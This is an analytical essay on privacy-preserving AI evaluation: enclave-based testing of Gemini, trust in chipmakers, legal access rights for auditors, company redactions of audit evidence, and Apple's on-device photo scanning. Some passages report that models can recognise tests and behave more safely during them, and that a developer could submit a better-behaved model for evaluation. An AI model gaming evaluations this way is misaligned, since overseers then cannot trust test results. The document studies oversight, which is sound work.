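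Trask and colleagues propose partial redaction, in which a developer may black out sections of its code as long as those sections use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two grids of numbers but not opening a network connection. A program checks that the hidden sections use only approved functions, so the evaluator knows that they can calculate but cannot send anything out. The same method can hide an evaluator's scoring code from the developer.

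The trial did not fully meet this standard. To make all of Gemini's code checkable, engineers would have had to replace Google's proprietary functions with open-source ones, and the team decided this was too much work for the project. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore could not inspect everything that handled its prompts.

The evaluators also had to trust Google in other ways. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild each version of the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and say future work will return to it.

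Isaac and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The joint report supports a weaker claim, that Google could have read the prompts only by hiding something in its unseen code or interfering with its own verification service. Either would have been much harder than looking at a server log, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to do it.

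### What the 2026 trial leaves open

The tests ran to completion, and AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them. In the joint report, Trask and colleagues don't report Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or the cost, and they make no comparison with the same test run in the ordinary way. The slowdown of under 5 per cent that they cite comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and was not measured during the trial. The trial is therefore evidence that organisations with something to lose will agree to such a test and can complete it, but it provides no evidence about how safe the model is or how much leaked questions had raised earlier scores.

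The term "double-blind" could mislead anyone who knows it from medicine, where neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is receiving the real drug. AVERI and the Singapore institute knew which model they were testing, which could have influenced whoever graded the answers, and Google knew that a test was taking place. None of the seven steps checks that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, so a developer could submit a better-behaved version. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, only its highest level of audit could rule out serious deception by a company, and that level is not yet feasible.

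The trial was also limited by model size. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and ran on a single H100 chip, although participants called it "frontier-class". The largest models have trillions of parameters and need many machines, all of which would have to be sealed and connected by encrypted links. Trask and colleagues describe this as the next milestone. They think the main bottleneck is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, and they hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

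The published accounts come from the participants, whose roles overlap. Half of the joint report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and Trask, who also co-wrote the original framework, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined discloses that Google was among the early funders of PySyft. The claim that the evaluators' prompts stayed secret depends on statements by organisations that wanted the trial to succeed. These ties don't make the account wrong, and it is to the participants' credit that they were open about the uninspected code.

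The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body within NIST, may provide a more independent view. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement contains no results.

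NIST runs a separate programme that protects test questions by a more traditional method. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them on hidden data in its own closed environment, starting with image analysis. This is close to the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggest as an alternative to cryptography. This approach avoids having to check secret code inside an enclave, but both sides have to trust the intermediary.

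## What critics say the technology cannot settle

Better engineering could close some of the gaps in the Gemini trial, such as AVERI's inability to inspect certain code, but it would not settle who sets the rules, who may refuse a question, or whether an auditor knows what to ask. Few of the critics who raise these problems mention structured transparency by name, and most are writing about particular technologies or about AI audits in general.

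### Who decides what counts as an ideal flow

Trask and colleagues concede that their tools can serve harmful ends. They ask of any supposedly ideal information flow, "ideal for whom?", and note that the people with the power to design a system may have very different ideals from those of its average user.

Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, had made a related point five months earlier in *Privacy is not the problem with the Apple-Google contact-tracing toolkit* (2020). Apple and Google had built a system into their phones to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and compared them on the handset, so nobody held a central list of who had met whom. Veale had helped design the protocol that the companies adapted and favoured keeping the data off a central server, but he worried that two firms could decide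 what most of the world's smartphones would and would not calculate. When the French government wanted a more centralised app, Apple declined to change the iPhone settings that kept the app from working properly.

Veale was criticising control of the technology, and the framework had not yet appeared. His example is still a difficult one for it, because the system protected people's contacts well and left two companies in charge. (Some French citizens may have been glad of that, since the alternative was a government database.)

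Trask and colleagues' answer is flow governance, which they define as a guarantee for each party with "standing" over how information should be used. In their smart-meter example, consumer groups and environmental organisations would share control of the data, so that the meter company could not change its use alone. They also expect the tools to weaken companies' claims that they need a copy of people's data to provide a service. But their definition leaves open who has standing. An elected government would seem to have a good claim, yet France's government did not get a share of control.

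Strict enforcement can also keep a bad information flow hidden. An employee who discovers wrongdoing can leak a document because documents are easy to copy, and strict enforcement could remove that option. Trask and colleagues remark in passing that the copy problem "arguably should not be" solved.

### The owner's right to refuse

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that in OpenMined's deployments until then, the company being examined could refuse any question. They support the technology but are concerned about the terms on which companies have used it.

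In the Dailymotion trial, researchers asked whether the site's algorithm gave extra promotion to highly suggestive videos, and found that it did not. That finding is useful, but if companies approve only the questions they expect to pass, the published answers will make them look better than they are. Readers can't correct for this unless they learn which questions a company turned down.

Beers and Toner want laws that require companies to grant access. They argue that lawmakers can now concentrate on this because companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make social media companies give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

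The European Union already imposes a duty of this kind. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides. The rules allow for a secure environment where researchers can analyse data without taking it away, so a platform that objects on trade-secret grounds may have to host the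 analysis.

Article 40 does not cover AI developers as such. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator, the European Commission, request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But for independent evaluators, the EU has a voluntary code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what this means in practice.

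Companies keep subtler forms of control when access is voluntary. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. More than 100 people had by then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter demanding that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's separate standard for independence cannot remove the pressure to be lenient that evaluators face when they hope to be invited back. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because evaluators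 would no longer depend on the company's goodwill for their next invitation.

A company can also answer the questions and then restrict who sees the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The contract did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

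When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

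Privacy technology might reduce this trade-off somewhat. For instance, the committee could appoint someone to rerun METR's calculations on the hidden data, and could then receive proof that the published figures followed from it. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a proof of the arithmetic would not show which one was right. Someone also has to compel Anthropic to take part. Beers and Toner are right that the remedy for the owner's veto is mainly legal, and the technology helps by making a legal duty harder to resist.

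### Not knowing what to ask

A sniffer dog is useful to an officer looking for a bomb, but an auditor often starts without knowing what is wrong. Several AI companies promised outsiders access to their operations in autumn 2026, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful.

Even a company may not know the right question to ask about itself. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. An auditor with a fixed list of questions could easily have missed the gap too.

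A correct answer to a narrow question can also mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

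If a regulator had asked for a zero-knowledge proof of whether that indicator exceeded two, it would have received a verified "no" without learning how close the figure was or how uncertain the company was. METR had wider access and reached a more useful conclusion. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

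A similar example is an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They probably could not have requested those examples through a system of pre-agreed questions, because they would have had to know about them first. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

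Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra is discussing audits in general, but the argument applies strongly to proofs of computation, which need an exact statement to prove.

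Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had warned about models that can recognise a test and behave more safely during it. Hiding the questions from the developer does not prevent this, because the model still has to read them. Apollo sells monitoring software and was seeking work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from deeper access, though its examples don't depend on that.

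One response is to let evaluators run much deeper tests inside an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a standard interface through which evaluators could study signals from a model's internal computations without seeing its weights. Other controls would limit what could leave the enclave. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

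The other response is to give selected people access and bind them by contract. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI, sets out how to do this more safely. It draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The report distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read the answers. At the middle level, they might also see some internal signals or retrain the model on their own data. At the highest, they can examine everything, including the weights and training data. Each step up allows a more rigorous evaluation but increases the danger of theft, accidental exposure or access that continues after the job has ended. The proposed controls include time limits, giving people only the access they need, and contractual obligations on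 both sides.

| | Vetted people under contract | Deep tests inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can study | Whatever the company agrees to show, including internal reports and data | Signals from inside the model |
| What protects the company's secrets | Vetting, security rules and the threat of legal action | Hardware and limits on what leaves the enclave |
| Following up a surprise | Possible within the agreed terms | Possible if the interface supports the new test |
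| State in late 2026 | In use | Design |

The ICML proposal would help an evaluator search a model for hidden abilities and ask many questions without writing them down in advance. Each answer would still reveal something, so a permissive interface would eventually reveal more of what the developer wants to hide. An enclave that holds a model also does not include the company's incident records or its staff's doubts. A broad investigation still requires someone to read widely, and protecting the company's information then depends mostly on the reader's honesty and the contract.

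That arrangement has its own weakness, since the public sees only what the company releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted an entire incident that its model, Claude, had judged among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude criticized this in writing, saying the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

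### Trust in the chipmaker

The 2020 paper says the tools offer "a solution" to the recursive oversight problem, but OpenMined's later work with enclaves gives reason to qualify this. In the 2024 rehearsal, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that anyone could run such a service, but the participants would have to trust whoever did. They also had to trust the chip makers, whose keys sign the attestation. When an enclave has a security flaw, as earlier ones did, users largely depend on the chip maker to fix it.

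The arrangement relies on powerful parties, including a chipmaker, that participants cannot check for themselves. Secret sharing would avoid relying on the chipmaker, but it would need several organisations trusted not to collude and would be far slower for a large model.

One defence of enclaves is that they require a narrower kind of trust than a human auditor does. An accountant who has certified a company's books could describe them to a friend, whereas a chipmaker learns nothing from an enclave that works as designed. To misuse its position, the chipmaker would have to sabotage its own product or sign a false statement, and would risk losing the customers who had paid for secrecy.

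Participants can also divide the checking between verification services. If two services each had an independent one in 20 chance of being dishonest, the chance that both were dishonest would be one in 400. This does not help with a fault in the chip, because both services would be checking signatures from the same hardware.

For an ordinary commercial evaluation, the narrower form of trust is much better than handing over the weights or the questions. It is less convincing when the company that runs the hardware has a stake in the result, as Google did in the 2026 trial. It may not be enough between rival states, because a Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept an American chipmaker's signature as proof of what an American data centre was running.

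### When precision makes it easier to search everyone

Trask and colleagues suggested in 2020 that lawmakers could require companies to keep personal data on users' own devices. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would do much of its processing on users' iPhones, checking photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before the phones uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

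The phone would turn each photo into a short code designed to stay the same if someone resized the image, and compare it with codes on an encrypted list. The result would be unreadable on the phone, so the owner could not tell whether a photo had matched. The phone would then attach an encrypted record to the photo. Apple could open the records of matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. This limit relied on a threshold scheme like the one the cryptographers adopted for their election, but with 30 shares needed instead of two. Apple's staff would then look at the matching images and report confirmed cases to a US child-protection organisation.

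This was an impressive piece of structured transparency. Other companies searched for such images on servers where they could read every photo, whereas Apple would learn nothing about an account below the threshold. Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion per year, or about one mistake in a thousand years across a billion accounts.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, fourteen computer scientists and security experts objected to scanning on people's devices in general (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Their main argument was that even if the scan made no errors, a government could demand additions to the list of images it searched for, because a program that compares codes works equally well on images of abuse and on political cartoons. Only Apple's policy limited the search to photos on their way to iCloud, and a later version could examine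 everything on the phone. They also objected to searching the devices of people who were not suspected of anything, and thought that determined criminals would find ways to evade the scan.

Apple promised to refuse government demands. It paused its scanning plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The company later said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

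Apple's plan is a useful test of three safeguards that Drexler proposes in *Security without Dystopia*.

A query budget limits what human investigators can ask, and Apple's proposed threshold of 30 matches would similarly have limited what its staff could see. Neither limits the automatic search, which covers everyone's data before any human makes a query. A cap on the length of the list of images to be matched, or on how often it could change, would have been closer to what the critics wanted.

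Drexler would also require several parties to approve sensitive actions. Apple planned a similar rule, under which it would use only codes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. That would stop one organisation from adding a picture of a protester, but it would be less effective if two governments wanted the same picture on the list, or if one of them passed a law requiring Apple to drop the rule. Ordinary users could not check the list themselves, because it was encrypted and possessing the images is a crime. Apple offered them a way to confirm that every phone had the same list, which is valuable but doesn't reveal what is on it.

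Permissions that overseers can revoke would help against misuse only if the overseers found out about it and wanted to stop it. Apple could cancel its plan because the plan was voluntary, but a company under a legal order could not simply withdraw. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages.

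Drexler's safeguards would therefore protect people fairly well against a curious employee or a single corrupt agency, but much less against a government that can change the rules for all the key-holders at once. His outline also gives AI programs access to far richer information than a list of known images, so the people who maintain those programs would have more to search for, and outsiders would find it harder to tell what they were searching for.
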